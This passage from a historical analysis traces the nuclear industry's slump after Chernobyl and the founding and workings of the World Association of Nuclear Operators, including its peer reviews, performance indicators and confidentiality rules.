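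The fall in oil prices also cut the Soviet Union's main source of revenue just as it had to pay for Chernobyl, as Csereklyei points out. The government might have abandoned some of these projects for lack of money even without protests, though Krasnodar and Ignalina do look like victories for public opinion.

### How much of the slump was due to the accident

Reactor orders had been falling for about a decade before Chernobyl. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, dates the start of the decline in new building to 1975, and Csereklyei dates the sharp fall in construction starts to 1977. American utilities placed their last order in 1978 and cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. They cancelled 117 reactors between 1972 and 1990, according to *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry*.

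De Bondt and Makhija (1988), in *Throwing good money after bad*, attribute this to inflation, licensing delays, uncertainty about future safety rules and the tactics of environmental groups. They write that these problems had "already become chronic by 1979" and that Three Mile Island only aggravated them. Growth in electricity demand had also slowed. Then in 1985 Saudi Arabia raised its oil output from 2 million to 6 million barrels a day, the price collapsed, and a few months before Chernobyl reactors had to compete with cheaper fuel.

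When a utility abandoned a plant, state regulators decided whether it could recover the money through higher prices, so customers bore some of the cost of the slump.

Csereklyei tried to separate the accidents from these other influences. Her data cover the reactor capacity on which 31 countries began construction each year from 1965 to 2009. She controlled for energy consumption, national income, inflation, interest rates, and the tendency of countries already building reactors to keep building them. She found that Chernobyl had a worldwide effect on construction starts, though it wore off after ten to thirty years in some groups of countries, and that Three Mile Island had none. She did not control for the price of oil, so some of the effect she attributes to Chernobyl may be due to the collapse in oil prices. Her finding on Three Mile Island is also open to dispute, since Fuhrmann (2012)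 found that both accidents had a significant effect on construction.

Makarin and colleagues counted the reactors operating in 34 countries and compared yearly growth before and after 1986. In the fifteen countries that were democracies in 1985, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors, growth fell by about 0.7 reactors per country per year in the simplest version of the calculation, or roughly ten reactors a year across the group. In the other nineteen countries, growth did not fall in the simplest version, but it fell by about 0.3 once the calculation allowed for each country's own trend.

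Chernobyl probably did not cause all of this drop. Reactors take many years to build, so one that opened in 1988 probably got its approval around 1980, and a utility that decided in May 1986 not to order a reactor would barely have affected the count before the 1990s. But the count stopped climbing almost at once. Closures and delays can account for some of that. The working paper *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies, and Seabrook is a good example. But much of the slowdown must come from utilities having stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s.

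The accident was probably the main reason why Italy gave up nuclear power when it did and why the Soviet Union stopped expanding its Chernobyl-type stations. It also took about 2 per cent off the value of American utilities. It can't explain why American orders dried up eight years earlier, and it explains only part of the worldwide stagnation, in which the number of operating reactors rose only from 420 in 1989 to 443 in 2019, by the count in Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. In many countries it may have removed the chance of a recovery, because utilities that might have started ordering again in the 1990s, when their older plants needed replacing, would have faced a public that remembered Chernobyl.

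Operators in France and Japan seem to have lost the least, since their governments kept approving reactors, but they also had the most still at risk. Électricité de France had 43 reactors by 1985, second only to the total in the United States, and its future depended on continued support from a single government.

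## 1987 to 1989: from the Paris meeting to the Moscow charter

In October 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl, senior electricity executives met in Paris to discuss setting up a worldwide version of INPO. INPO and UNIPEDE, the association of European electricity producers, called the meeting, and Électricité de France hosted it. The chairman was Lord Marshall of Goring, a physicist who ran the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned company that produced the electricity for England and Wales.

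Marshall described the founding to government delegates at the IAEA's General Conference in September 1990. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1991), he said that American utilities had seen the need for such a body immediately after Chernobyl, and that Électricité de France and other European companies soon took up the idea. He also said that Soviet operators accepted it in Paris and that every nuclear operator in the world agreed to it in principle. Zack Pate, who had helped bring the executives together as INPO's president, recalled slightly less agreement. In the NRC's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002), he said that the executives came from 29 countries and that virtually all of them were committed to the plan.

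The Soviet operators mattered most because the Chernobyl accident had happened at one of their plants. In July 1986 the Soviet government put Nikolai Lukonin in charge of a new ministry of atomic energy. At the end of September 1987 he and other officials gave a press conference in Vienna about their nuclear programme, during an IAEA conference that drew experts from about 40 countries (Bennett, Fischer and Nechaev, 1987, *Nuclear power performance & safety*). The Paris meeting followed within weeks.

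Planning took about another year, and on 15 May 1989 Marshall and Lukonin hosted the inaugural meeting in Moscow. Marshall told the opening session that the utilities should have set up "this school" years before. "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us," he said, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*.

Accounts differ on how many operators signed the charter. The Los Angeles Times reported that nearly all of the 150 authorities running nuclear plants in 31 countries had gathered to sign it. *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989), published in The Christian Science Monitor two days after the meeting, reported that all 150 had gathered. The two reports share so much wording that they probably come from the same news agency, and the second dropped the word "nearly". Later accounts give about 140 delegates, which fits "nearly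 all of 150", and 29 or 30 countries. Thirty-one seems the best figure for the countries, because an American signatory's company also gives it, in Lukowski (2017), *Fort Calhoun Station*. Twenty-nine is Pate's count for the Paris meeting, and later writers may have carried it over to Moscow. China and Romania, which had no working nuclear plants yet, stayed out at first.

Sources also disagree about who was the first president. WANO gave Lukonin that title when it honoured its founders in 2019. The Princeton Alumni Weekly's *William States Lee III ’51* gives it to William Lee, the head of Duke Power in North Carolina and INPO's first chairman, and a tribute to Lee published by the National Academies Press dates his presidency from 1989 to 1991. Those are the years between the Moscow meeting and the next general meeting, which the members planned to hold in Atlanta in April 1991. The most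 likely explanation is that Lukonin presided in Moscow as the host and Lee then held the office until Atlanta. The discrepancy matters little, since Pate described the presidency as honorary. All the accounts agree that the members elected Marshall as the first chairman of the governing board.

### The regulators had signed first

By then American and Soviet regulators had already had an agreement for a year. The two governments had exchanged information on reactor safety until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and began talking again after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in 1985. *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, by the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock, describes how wary both sides remained. An American team toured Soviet plants, including Chernobyl, in March 1987 and found its hosts in no hurry to discuss formal cooperation. Military representatives in Washington opposed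 the talks, and at one meeting an officer climbed on a chair to tell the other officials that they were ruining their grandchildren's lives.

Reagan and Gorbachev jointly called for an agreement in December 1987. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, signed it with his Soviet counterpart in April 1988, on the second anniversary of Chernobyl. The agreement set up ten working groups to cover regulation, operations, research and radiation protection.

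For a week of meetings in June 1989, held as part of the exchange, the Soviet side gave the Americans reports on equipment failures at its plants, according to a list kept by the NRC (1989). It also gave them a paper on preventing one type of reactor from running in a state where hotter cooling water raises its power. In that state, a small disturbance can grow.

Some American officials thought this was too little. In October 1989 James Watkins, the Secretary of Energy, proposed a new programme to improve the running of Soviet plants. His staff dismissed the existing arrangement as "primarily a passive exchange of information" (US Department of Energy, 1989). Watkins wanted the main exchange to be between American industry, such as INPO or the utilities, and the people responsible for running the Soviet plants. He also wanted the Soviet side to agree to milestones, so that both governments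 could see whether anything had changed.

Going to the operators made sense. Soviet inspectors told visiting NRC colleagues that they felt unable to get faulty designs corrected or to influence the agencies that drew them up. Regulators in that position could learn a lot from the NRC and still change little at a plant. Operators could not redesign their reactors either, but they could rewrite their procedures and retrain their crews.

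Watkins wrote to Pate as the president of INPO and did not mention WANO in any of his letters, although it was five months old and had been set up for much the same purpose. Perhaps he wanted a programme that the American government could steer, or WANO was not yet well known in Washington. His staff also expected objections from the Department of Defense, which might fear that teaching the Soviets to run power stations better would also improve how they ran their military reactors.

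### What the members promised

According to Lukowski, the operators who signed the charter agreed to share information on running their plants safely and reliably, and to give one another detailed reports of mishaps. The Christian Science Monitor listed a joint database and direct contact between the staff of different plants among the association's aims. Marshall described the duty to report more strictly, saying that every member had to tell the others about any incident immediately, frankly and in full, and that no member could publish the reports or pass them to the press.

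The operators gave WANO no power to regulate them, did not set it up to lobby governments, and accepted no penalty for breaking their promises. Marshall told the IAEA's delegates that it dealt only with operational safety, and called it "a kind of club". It is a company limited by guarantee, registered in England and Wales (WANO, 2024). Such a company has no shareholders, and its members promise only to contribute a fixed sum if it is wound up. American companies and a Soviet ministry could therefore belong to the same body without a treaty between their governments.

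The founders took much less from INPO than Marshall's praise of it might suggest. INPO's method was to evaluate and score plants, but WANO began without evaluations. Pate told the NRC that peer reviews were not in the original programme and that members accepted them only slowly, after trials in 1992 and 1993. The founders may have had to choose between inspecting plants and getting every operator to join. A Soviet ministry that had only just begun to let foreigners in was unlikely to agree to inspections in 1989, and an inspectorate without the Soviet plants would have missed the ones that worried everybody.

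In the example of the ten operators, a large enough penalty made the precaution worth taking, but a large enough cut in its cost would have done the same. Promises without penalties might therefore work if they were made easier to keep. Confidentiality makes honest reporting less damaging to an operator, because much of the harm in admitting a mistake comes from what newspapers, politicians and regulators do with the admission. It does not lower the cost of new equipment or longer training.

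Secrecy leaves room for free riding, though. An operator could read everyone else's reports and send in none of its own, and the others might never know it had anything to report. Marshall told the IAEA in 1990 that the system was working well "after a brief period of hesitancy". This is weak evidence, because he gave no figures and chaired the organisation he was praising.

### Four centres and a small office in London

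WANO's members received its programmes through regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. A small London office coordinated the centres but did not direct them. Marshall said that the members themselves did the main work, and he was pleased when two plants extended their exchange without a suggestion from him, the London office or any of the centres.

Pate told the NRC that WANO used regional centres because they helped with barriers of language and culture. But operators tended to choose a centre that knew their type of reactor, even if it was in another region. By 2002 Romania belonged to the Atlanta centre because it had built a Canadian reactor, and Slovenia did because its plant came from Westinghouse, an American manufacturer. China, which had bought French reactors, belonged to both Tokyo and Paris. All the operators in the Moscow centre had Soviet-designed plants.

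Grouping operators by reactor type made technical sense, because news of a fault in one Soviet-designed reactor is most useful to people who run others like it. But it also meant that the operators with the weakest reputation for safety dealt mainly with one another, unless someone arranged for them to meet the rest.

The design also spread power evenly. By 2002 each centre had its own board and three seats on the main governing board, so the Atlanta and Paris centres together had six of the twelve seats and could not outvote the other two. A Soviet minister could more easily join an association in which the Americans did not have a majority. But the design left the central office weak. Even the chairmen worked from their own countries, Pate from Atlanta and his successor from Japan, and Pate told the NRC that the members had come to see that the London office needed strengthening.

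### The first exchange visits

Before WANO, Marshall said, scientists, designers, regulators and governments from different countries had often worked together, but nuclear operators rarely had. The manager of a Soviet plant would not normally expect ever to visit a Western one. Marshall therefore set a target for every nuclear plant in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe to take part in at least one exchange of visits before the Atlanta meeting in April 1991.

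One of the first exchanges began in August 1989, between Zaporizhzhia, a large plant in southern Ukraine, and Catawba, a Duke Power plant in South Carolina. Lee's company was therefore among the first to do what he had asked of the others. Both plants had pressurised-water reactors, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the core, so their engineers would have recognised much of each other's equipment. Operators of the RBMK, the type that had exploded at Chernobyl, could learn less about their own reactors from visiting an American plant, because the United States had no similar commercial power reactors.

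The first visits lasted two weeks. By September 1990 the two plants had agreed to hold further visits of three months, with topics settled in advance. Marshall said that this exchange of information was turning into technical assistance. The connection lasted. *Zaporozhye (Zaporizhzhya) Nuclear Power Plant*, a profile of the station, records that Zaporizhzhia became a twin of Catawba and of plants in France and Germany, and that in 1993 it signed a contract with a subsidiary of Duke. Western operators could gain some business from helping Soviet ones, although nothing suggests that Duke joined WANO for that reason.

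The visits also avoided the free-rider problem, because engineers who visit another plant bring home what they learn, and an operator that sends no one gets nothing. The visits were a sensible first activity, since members would want to take part even without a shared stake.

### What the Western operators wanted

Chernobyl had hurt Western operators' share prices and building plans, and they wanted the public to trust nuclear power again. Marshall closed his speech to the IAEA by hoping that WANO would assist "the return of nuclear power worldwide". Tom Mitchell, a later chairman of WANO, made the same commercial argument in 2019, saying that Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had damaged the industry's reputation, weakened its growth and driven up its costs.

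The nuclear operators of 1989 had real regional differences but hardly competed with one another, although WANO's website now claims that their leaders "set aside their competitive and regional differences". A utility in Nebraska could not sell electricity to customers in Kyiv. This lack of competition made it easier for operators to share operating experience than it would be for, say, two car-makers.

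The Western operators also wanted to see inside Soviet plants. Marshall said that each member had "a powerful interest" in how the others managed their plants, and that fear of another member's mistake held the association together. He insisted that information had to flow in both directions, but his target for visits covered only plants in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Operators who suspect that a few plants are much riskier than the rest, like the one bad plant in the invented example, will want to know what happens there.

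Watkins's letters suggest what the Americans expected to find. He wanted Soviet plants to have symptom-based emergency procedures, which tell a crew how to respond to instrument readings. With the older event-based procedures, the crew first had to work out which kind of accident was happening, and the crew at Three Mile Island had got that wrong. Watkins also asked for drawings that showed each plant as built, training based on an analysis of each job, and outside evaluation. American utilities had adopted much of this only in the previous ten years.

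### What the Soviet ministry wanted

Soviet motives are harder to document, since most of the evidence is indirect or dates from later. The clearest evidence concerns operating practice. In September 1991 Anatoly Kontsevoy, the director of WANO's Moscow centre, visited the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska and watched INPO carry out an evaluation. Lukowski reports that Kontsevoy was studying the method so that he could start something similar in the Soviet Union, and that he had never seen a plant able to offer such extensive training. His praise for the training may have been politeness, but he probably sat through the evaluation because the method interested him.

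Kontsevoy's visit came more than two years after the charter. The charter's timing suggests that the ministry's more urgent need was support at home. Protests had already helped end the projects at Krasnodar and Ignalina, and the government gave up the last two reactors at Chernobyl less than four weeks before the Moscow meeting. The ministry therefore had good reason to be seen with American, French, British and Japanese operators who were willing to treat it as an equal.

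Other Soviet specialists were also worried about their standing. On 17 April 1989 they founded the Nuclear Society of the USSR (Ядерное Общество), which describes its work as helping to restore the profession's prestige after Chernobyl. Mitchell and Nikolai Sorokin, WANO's president, write in their preface to *Первый председатель* that WANO was founded amid deep public distrust of nuclear power. The book is a collection of memories of Marshall from the Музей мировой атомной энергетики, a Russian museum project.

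The ministry may also have wanted allies abroad because its own position was insecure. Watkins's staff noted in October 1989 that Moscow had been reorganising its nuclear establishment since the spring to bring civilian and military work under one management. They expected to need months to find out which officials to deal with. Membership of an international association could outlast such a reshuffle, especially for plant managers.

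### Safety, publicity or fewer rules

The operators said they founded WANO for safety's sake, and much of what they did in the first year fits that account. Three-month visits and confidential reports of mishaps go beyond what they would have needed merely to look respectable. Still, a general concern for safety does not explain why they waited until 1989. Operators outside the United States knew about Three Mile Island and could have copied INPO for most of the 1980s, but they set up a worldwide version only after a second accident had lost them money and public consent. Marshall acknowledged this with regret.

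Publicity was certainly one of the aims. Both newspapers reported that the founders wanted to improve the industry's image as well as prevent accidents, though the two reports probably count as one source. But a body concerned only with publicity would have looked different. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme set out to reassure outsiders directly. WANO promised its members that their reports would never reach the press, so it could not show the public evidence that plants were improving. The signing in Moscow could reassure the public, but after that people mostly had to trust what the operators told them.

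It is plausible that operators wanted to head off binding international rules, because some governments were proposing them. On the morning that Marshall addressed the IAEA in September 1990, Italy's delegate, Ms Agnelli, asked for the agency's safety standards to become a binding minimum in every country. She also wanted the agency to be able to assess safety in any country without an invitation. Marshall's speech can be read as an answer to her. He said that whether an accident happened depended on the operators and not on governments, regulators or designers. He was wrong about the designers, as the changes to the Chernobyl-type reactors showed, and his argument would have suited any operator that wanted governments not to interfere.

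The IAEA knew that some operators felt this way. In *The International Framework For Nuclear Power*, an IAEA speech to a later WANO general meeting in Paris, the speaker joked about members who saw government as an "adversary meddling in your business".

But no founder is on record as giving this reason, and it doesn't fit the members well. Western operators already worked under national regulators, so a worldwide minimum would have burdened them less than it would have burdened the Soviet plants, and Gorbachev was himself calling for an international safety regime. Governments also owned many of the operators. When a British member of parliament asked which officials had represented the Department of Energy at the Moscow launch, the minister Michael Spicer replied that none had (Hansard, 1989). He welcomed WANO and called it "independent of Government". That description was generous, because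 WANO's chairman ran a state-owned company and a Soviet minister co-hosted the launch.

Governments had their own reasons for avoiding binding rules. Even Agnelli accepted that national authorities would have to keep checking their own plants, partly because of "the problems of national sovereignty". The later Convention on Nuclear Safety has no sanctions, and states unwilling to let foreigners police their reactors would probably have drafted it that way even without WANO.

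## 1989 to 2010: how operators inspect each other and who sees the results

WANO did no inspections when it began in 1989. By 2002, teams from other operators had inspected most of the world's nuclear stations, at the stations' invitation.

The exchange visits came first. In 1990 operators began sending WANO the same few performance figures for each of their reactors, and in 1992 an international team carried out the first peer review at Paks, a Hungarian plant with Soviet-designed reactors, according to WANO's chronology. Pate, who chaired WANO from 1997 to 2002, told the NRC in May 2002 that WANO held two trial reviews in each of its four regions in 1992 and 1993. The hosts then gave the other members very favourable accounts of the experience at the general meetings, held every two years.

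A plant manager in Bulgaria had more reason to accept a review on the word of a Hungarian who had just hosted one than on the recommendation of an American. Some members thought WANO was too American. In 1998 two former governors interviewed nearly 200 members, governors and staff for an internal review of the association. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported the complaint, along with Pate's reply that it might reflect how heavily WANO had relied on INPO in its early years.

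Peer review became a regular programme in about 1995, and the members set a target of reviewing half the world's stations by 2000. A station is a site with one or more reactors, and the world then had about 440 reactors at 200 stations. WANO had completed 8 reviews by the end of 1993, 24 by 1995, 62 by 1997 and 137 by 2000, according to the slides it prepared for Pate's appearance (WANO, 2002). By 2000 it had reviewed 62 per cent of stations, or about 124, so about a dozen of the reviews must have been repeat visits. The next target was to review every station by 2005, and by May 2002 WANO had reviewed 93 per cent or scheduled them for review.

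After that, WANO wanted each station to host a WANO review at least every six years and some outside review at least every three. INPO evaluations counted toward the three-year target, as did the reviews that Électricité de France ran from headquarters at its own plants. German utilities had a similar arrangement. According to *Operators*, an IAEA web page on operators' networks, the IAEA's missions counted too. American plants had a WANO review every six years and an INPO evaluation every two, while British Energy chose to have a WANO review every three.

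WANO was falling slightly behind its six-year rule. It carried out about 26 reviews a year between 1999 and 2002, and at that rate reviewing 200 stations would take nearly eight years. Alexey Kovynev, a Ukrainian engineer who had taken part in a review, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 2014 that WANO had completed more than 500, at "nearly every" operating plant. That works out at about 28 a year since 2002, or one visit to each station every seven years. "Nearly every" also suggests that a few plants had still not been reviewed nine years after the deadline, though some of those may have been new.

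### One review from start to finish

A review began with a request from the plant. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003), written for a research project funded by the European Commission, describes the procedure from WANO's documents and from meetings with its staff in Paris. WANO treated the station manager as its customer. Its staff visited beforehand, and the plant prepared an information package for each reviewer. Many plants also inspected themselves first, some hoping to leave the reviewers less to find.

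Pate thought this preparation was perhaps half the benefit of a review. It meant that reviewers saw the plant at its best, but fixing faults in the month before a review still improved the plant.

The team had a leader, an assistant leader and two reviewers for each area. Every review covered at least six areas: organisation and administration, operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, and how well the plant learned from its own mishaps and those at other plants. A full review added chemistry, training, fire protection and emergency preparedness. A team covering six areas therefore had fourteen people, and Pate described a typical team as about sixteen.

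Pate's example was a review at Loviisa, a Finnish plant with Soviet-designed reactors, where he had attended the final meeting. About nine reviewers came from members of WANO's Moscow centre. Most of these were Russian, and the others came from Ukraine, Paks and a Czech plant. Four or five reviewers came from members of the Paris centre, including Électricité de France and a Spanish operator. Two came from Atlanta's members and one from Tokyo's. About twelve reviewers spoke Russian, and the team worked in that language, with interpreters for the others. The final report was in English. He said it helped greatly that a team could use the operators' language. This is puzzling for a Finnish plant, and he may have been thinking of the Moscow centre's usual practice.

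Mixed teams were useful because people who have worked only in one country's plants can mistake a strange habit for a normal one. Pate said the regional centres tended to fill teams with their own people, and he wanted the London office to push them to include people from other regions.

The reviewers measured the plant against written performance objectives and criteria, which WANO kept closely matched to INPO's. The Paris centre's members had fire protection added in 1997, and R. Vella presented the new text that November at a symposium whose proceedings the IAEA published as *Upgrading of fire safety in nuclear power plants* (1998). The objective for managing fire protection requires only "effective implementation and control of fire protection activities", and about fifteen criteria give more specific requirements. For example, staff should study past fires for trends, and the emergency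 plans should cover a fire that breaks out at the same time as a nuclear accident.

Vella warned reviewers not to treat the criteria as a checklist, because a plant could meet all of them and still miss the objective, or achieve the objective without meeting them all. The standard was excellence, which WANO defined as a goal always higher than the plant's present performance, so no plant could pass outright. Reviewers therefore had to use their judgement, with some practical hints. In the control room, they were to make sure that a carbon dioxide fire-extinguishing system could not harm the crew. They were also to ask the operators how they would call the fire brigade and what they would tell it, and compare the answers with the plant's written procedures.

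The team usually stayed three weeks. It spent the first on training and getting to know the plant, and the second watching people work and talking to them. Direct observation can reveal problems that a plant's records would be unlikely to show. At the same IAEA symposium, D. S. Mowrer, a fire-safety engineer, described an inspector at an unnamed plant who picked a fire hose at random and opened the valve. Water flowed well for about thirty seconds and then slowed to a trickle, because clams had entered the pipes from the river and their shells had blocked the nozzle.

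Each day the reviewers brought their observations to a team meeting, where the others challenged them by asking "so what?", since a practice that looked odd to a Spanish engineer might be safe. They also met the plant's own staff every day to check their facts. In the third week they grouped the observations into findings and wrote them up in neutral language that criticised no individual, and the team leader toned down anything too blunt. An "exit representative" joined them at this stage to make sure the team agreed on its conclusions.

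The leader and the exit representative then took three to five weeks to finish the report. The leader presented it at an exit meeting to both the station manager and the company's chief executive. The same leader usually returned with a follow-up team 12 to 18 months later. Kovynev thought everyone was relieved when a review ended, because people who like their jobs don't enjoy having their performance reviewed.

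A review by sixteen people over three weeks takes 48 weeks of skilled work, about one person's working year, and the reviewers' employers charged only for direct costs. Operators had a reason to lend their engineers, who came home with ideas. Pate counted this learning among the main benefits of a review, and it discouraged free riding much as it had with the exchange visits.

Acting on the findings cost more than the inspection, however. The plant paid for any training, maintenance or equipment, and it could also decide to do nothing. Wahlström and colleagues reported that the same observations kept recurring. They suggested that some findings were too abstract for people to connect with their daily work, that others reflected dilemmas with no good solution, or that plants were too busy. They raised the problem with WANO's staff, who had no clear view of how to solve it.

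WANO's reviews were also gentler and narrower than INPO's. INPO scored every plant, whereas WANO gave scores only to members that asked, and Pate estimated that members in about a quarter of the countries did. INPO sent staff to help stations in trouble, but Pate said that WANO did little of this because a region had to find helpers who shared the plant's language and culture. WANO did offer technical support missions, in which a few experts spent about a week on a problem the plant had chosen. It had carried out nearly 40 of these by July 1998.

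Pate conceded to the NRC that the reviewers paid very little attention to a plant's design. This was a serious gap, because design had contributed to the Chernobyl accident.

### The figures that every plant reports

Reviews reached a station once in several years. The performance indicators reached every reactor every year. Operators sent WANO a few standard figures for each reactor, among them:

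- the capability factor, which is the share of its full output that the reactor was able to supply;
- the unplanned capability loss factor, which is the share lost to breakdowns and other surprises;
- the total radiation dose to staff;
- the rate of accidents at work.

WANO combined these into a single index, giving some more weight than others, and ranked the reactors by quartile, from the best quarter of the group to the worst.

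Pate told the NRC that sharing these figures was "highly motivational". Managers wanted to know which quartile they were in. Those in the bottom half worked to get out of it and called better plants for advice without prompting from WANO. WANO only had to run the database. In the example of the ten operators, the manager of the one bad plant probably did not know how bad it was. Such a manager could learn this from a ranking with almost no effort.

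The average index of the lowest quartile rose from 42.5 in 1990 to 78.9 in 2001, and Pate hoped it would soon reach double the 1990 figure, or 85. Over the same years the capability factor rose by about 9 per cent worldwide, which he equated to an extra 41,000 megawatts of generating capacity, or more than 40 large reactors. Operators therefore had a reason to improve their ranking that was unrelated to their neighbours' safety, because they could sell more electricity from a reactor that broke down less.

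It is hard to say how much of the improvement WANO caused because, as with INPO, there is no group of non-members to compare. The reactors in the lowest quartile changed over time, so part of the rise may come from bad plants closing. On the other hand, only 373 of the world's roughly 420 reactors reported in 1990. If the missing ones were worse than average, the true starting point was lower than 42.5 and the improvement larger.

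Plants in the former Soviet bloc also had help from Western governments. The European Union alone budgeted 13 million ecus, the forerunner of the euro, for safety at Ukrainian plants in 1997. Vince Madden, who ran WANO's London office, claimed only that the association had "helped contribute".

The operators also reported these figures themselves. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, had just returned from an international meeting where foreign regulators questioned him about performance indicators. He had the clear impression that some suspected manipulation, and he asked Pate how WANO could be sure of its data. Pate replied that its staff compared plants with one another and looked for figures that did not make sense, and that review teams occasionally checked some figures on site. They had found errors but, as far as he knew, no sign of deliberate misreporting.

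Checking for inconsistency offers some reassurance, but it catches careless mistakes more readily than plausible lies. A manager can climb a ranking either by running the plant better or by reporting better figures, and the second is easier. Even honest figures can mislead. Another commissioner, Greta Dicus, pointed out that the reported total dose to staff falls if a plant monitors fewer people. Pate admitted that he had not seriously thought about this, but said that staff numbers had not changed much in most countries outside the United States.

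Still, the indicators had an advantage over WANO's other exchanges, because everyone could see when an operator didn't send them. In the late 1990s, WANO received about 150 mishap reports a year from more than 430 reactors, or roughly one per reactor every three years. Nobody could tell whether the reactors that sent no reports had anything to report.

In 1998 all the members agreed to show one another the figures for each named plant. Governments were opening electricity markets to competition at the time, which might have made operators more secretive, at least towards domestic rivals. Madden told Nuclear Engineering International that he saw no sign of this and thought executives recognised their "shared vulnerability". He was speaking for WANO, but the agreement supports him, because a company that feared its rivals more than an accident elsewhere would be unlikely to give them a record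 of its breakdowns.

### Who may read a report

A peer review report went to the host operator and to WANO, and it had to stay within the association. Accounts differ on how much other members could see. Kovynev wrote that reports went only to the host company and the regional centres, which then looked for problems common to several plants and passed these on. But according to WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), the association's website for members holds the "results" of its reviews. Members could probably read summaries or findings, but not always the full report. Both sources describe a later period, and practice around 2000 may have been stricter.

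WANO did not send its reports to regulators, so a regulator that wanted one had to get it from the operator. WANO allowed its members to share reports with regulators but did not require it, and Pate said any other policy "would not be wise". He thought many operators, perhaps most, showed their regulator the results, and that regulators who asked generally got to see them and kept them confidential. Edward McGaffigan, an NRC commissioner, said somebody at INPO had once told him that when INPO and the NRC disagreed about a plant, he should believe whichever had the lower opinion of it.

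The rule is a good one, but it depends on a regulator that can form an opinion and act on it. Pate also told the NRC that regulators in some countries, which he would not name, lacked independence or authority. Such regulators are the least likely to demand a report from a powerful state company, so the rule was weakest in the countries that most needed it.

In 2009, World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* reported that the association considered its strict code of confidentiality essential to an open and honest exchange. Kovynev explained that a review depends on what the people who do the daily work tell the visitors, and that they will say less, and say it less accurately, if they expect to read it in the newspaper. He added that reviewers are technical experts with no training in dealing with the press.

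A maintenance foreman who admits that his crew skip a step when they are short of time takes a risk even if only his own managers find out.

The evidence that confidentiality makes reviews more candid is thin and comes mainly from people inside the industry. Wahlström and colleagues thought that WANO's reviews could be more candid than the IAEA's, whose reports often became public and tended to be "quite diplomatic" as a result. Comparing both kinds of report on the same plant would test this, but outsiders cannot read WANO's.

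Wahlström and colleagues also mention counterexamples in which reviews were made public. In the 1990s Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, had all its nuclear plants reviewed. The findings were so severe that the company shut several of them for long periods, and the full report was available on the internet. After an incident at the Barsebäck plant in 1992, Swedish utilities commissioned two reviews by outsiders and published both. These cases suggest that reviewers can be frank in a report that the public will read, although the staff who spoke to them may not have expected publication.

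Secrecy also weakened the pressure on chief executives, a drawback its defenders rarely mention. INPO's private scores worked because chief executives knew each other's scores. WANO scored few plants, and if other members could not read the full reports, a chief executive with a bad one had less reason to feel embarrassed. The indicators made up for some of this after 1998, but they measure how often a plant breaks down, not how its managers behave.

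### Chernobyl Unit 3 and Commonwealth Edison

By Pate's account, WANO broke its confidentiality rule once. Early in his chairmanship, a review team found what he called "some really troublesome situations" at Chernobyl's third reactor, which stood beside the destroyed one. The governing board asked the Ukrainian operator to give the IAEA a summary of the report, and decided to inform the safety representatives of the G7, which was negotiating the plant's closure. US Vice President Al Gore then wrote to Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, to press for improvements.

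Some of the findings soon reached the public. Nilsen (1997), in *Current Status, November 1997*, a bulletin from the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, reported that WANO's inspectors had found faulty equipment, inadequate fire protection and sloppy maintenance. Ukraine's own safety inspectors had spent two weeks at the reactor and complained about its management and breaches of radiation safety rules for staff.

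The operators had a stake in this plant because a second accident at Chernobyl, while Western governments were paying to deal with the first, would have been about the worst publicity nuclear power could get. The board members from outside the Moscow centre could have outvoted those inside it, though Pate did not say how the vote went.

But Chernobyl was an easy place to make an exception. Everyone involved already knew the plant was dangerous. Kuchma had promised to close it by 2000 if the West provided aid, though one of his ministers said in November 1997 that Ukraine might instead refurbish the third reactor and run it for another ten to fifteen years. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how the board would handle an equally bad report on a plant that no government was watching. It also did not require the board to publish anything.

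The other well-known case is American and involves an INPO report. Commonwealth Edison, a Chicago utility known as ComEd, ran the largest group of nuclear plants in the country. INPO briefed ComEd's board of directors in March 1996, according to the reform plan that ComEd sent to the NRC. In January 1997 the NRC wrote to ask why it should have confidence in the company's ability to run its plants. ComEd's executives answered in person at a Commission meeting that April.

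INPO evaluated ComEd again that summer and gave it a report in September 1997. The report became public in late November, when Nuclear Engineering International covered it. INPO concluded that the company's nuclear programme "has never run well" and would not do so until its management culture changed.

The embarrassing details included an incident at the Zion plant in February, when a worker had shut down a reactor by accident and then broken the rules by trying to restart it at once. One operator had refused to take up his assigned position on a shift, and two whole shifts had taken off their shirts at work to protest management policies. Over four and a half years, 104 people had held the top 30 jobs at the company's nuclear stations. INPO did say that one plant, Byron, had run well and two others were improving.

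Mike Wallace, who ran the company's nuclear plants, accepted the findings. He said they had contributed to the hiring of Oliver Kingsley, who had a reputation for turning around the Tennessee Valley Authority's troubled reactors. McGaffigan said in 2002 that INPO had published a letter to ComEd's board and that it had a profound effect, after the NRC's "watch lists" of poor plants had failed to get the company's attention. Pate, who was still running INPO in 1997, described it less dramatically, saying that INPO had wrestled with the company for a long time and in the end "just pushed harder".

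INPO had spoken privately to ComEd's directors eighteen months before the report that McGaffigan praised, and Peach Bottom's managers had ignored private criticism for about as long. Each company acted after INPO's criticism reached people beyond the executives it was aimed at, while the NRC was also applying pressure. ComEd may have feared the regulator more than it feared its peers. But McGaffigan was himself a regulator and had no obvious reason to give INPO credit that belonged to his own agency.

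Asked whether WANO might ever write such a letter, Pate cited the Chernobyl example and said that going beyond the confidentiality policy would be rare. Writing to a company's directors is harder for a worldwide body. Many of WANO's members were state companies, whose boards answered to ministers instead of shareholders.

### The IAEA's missions

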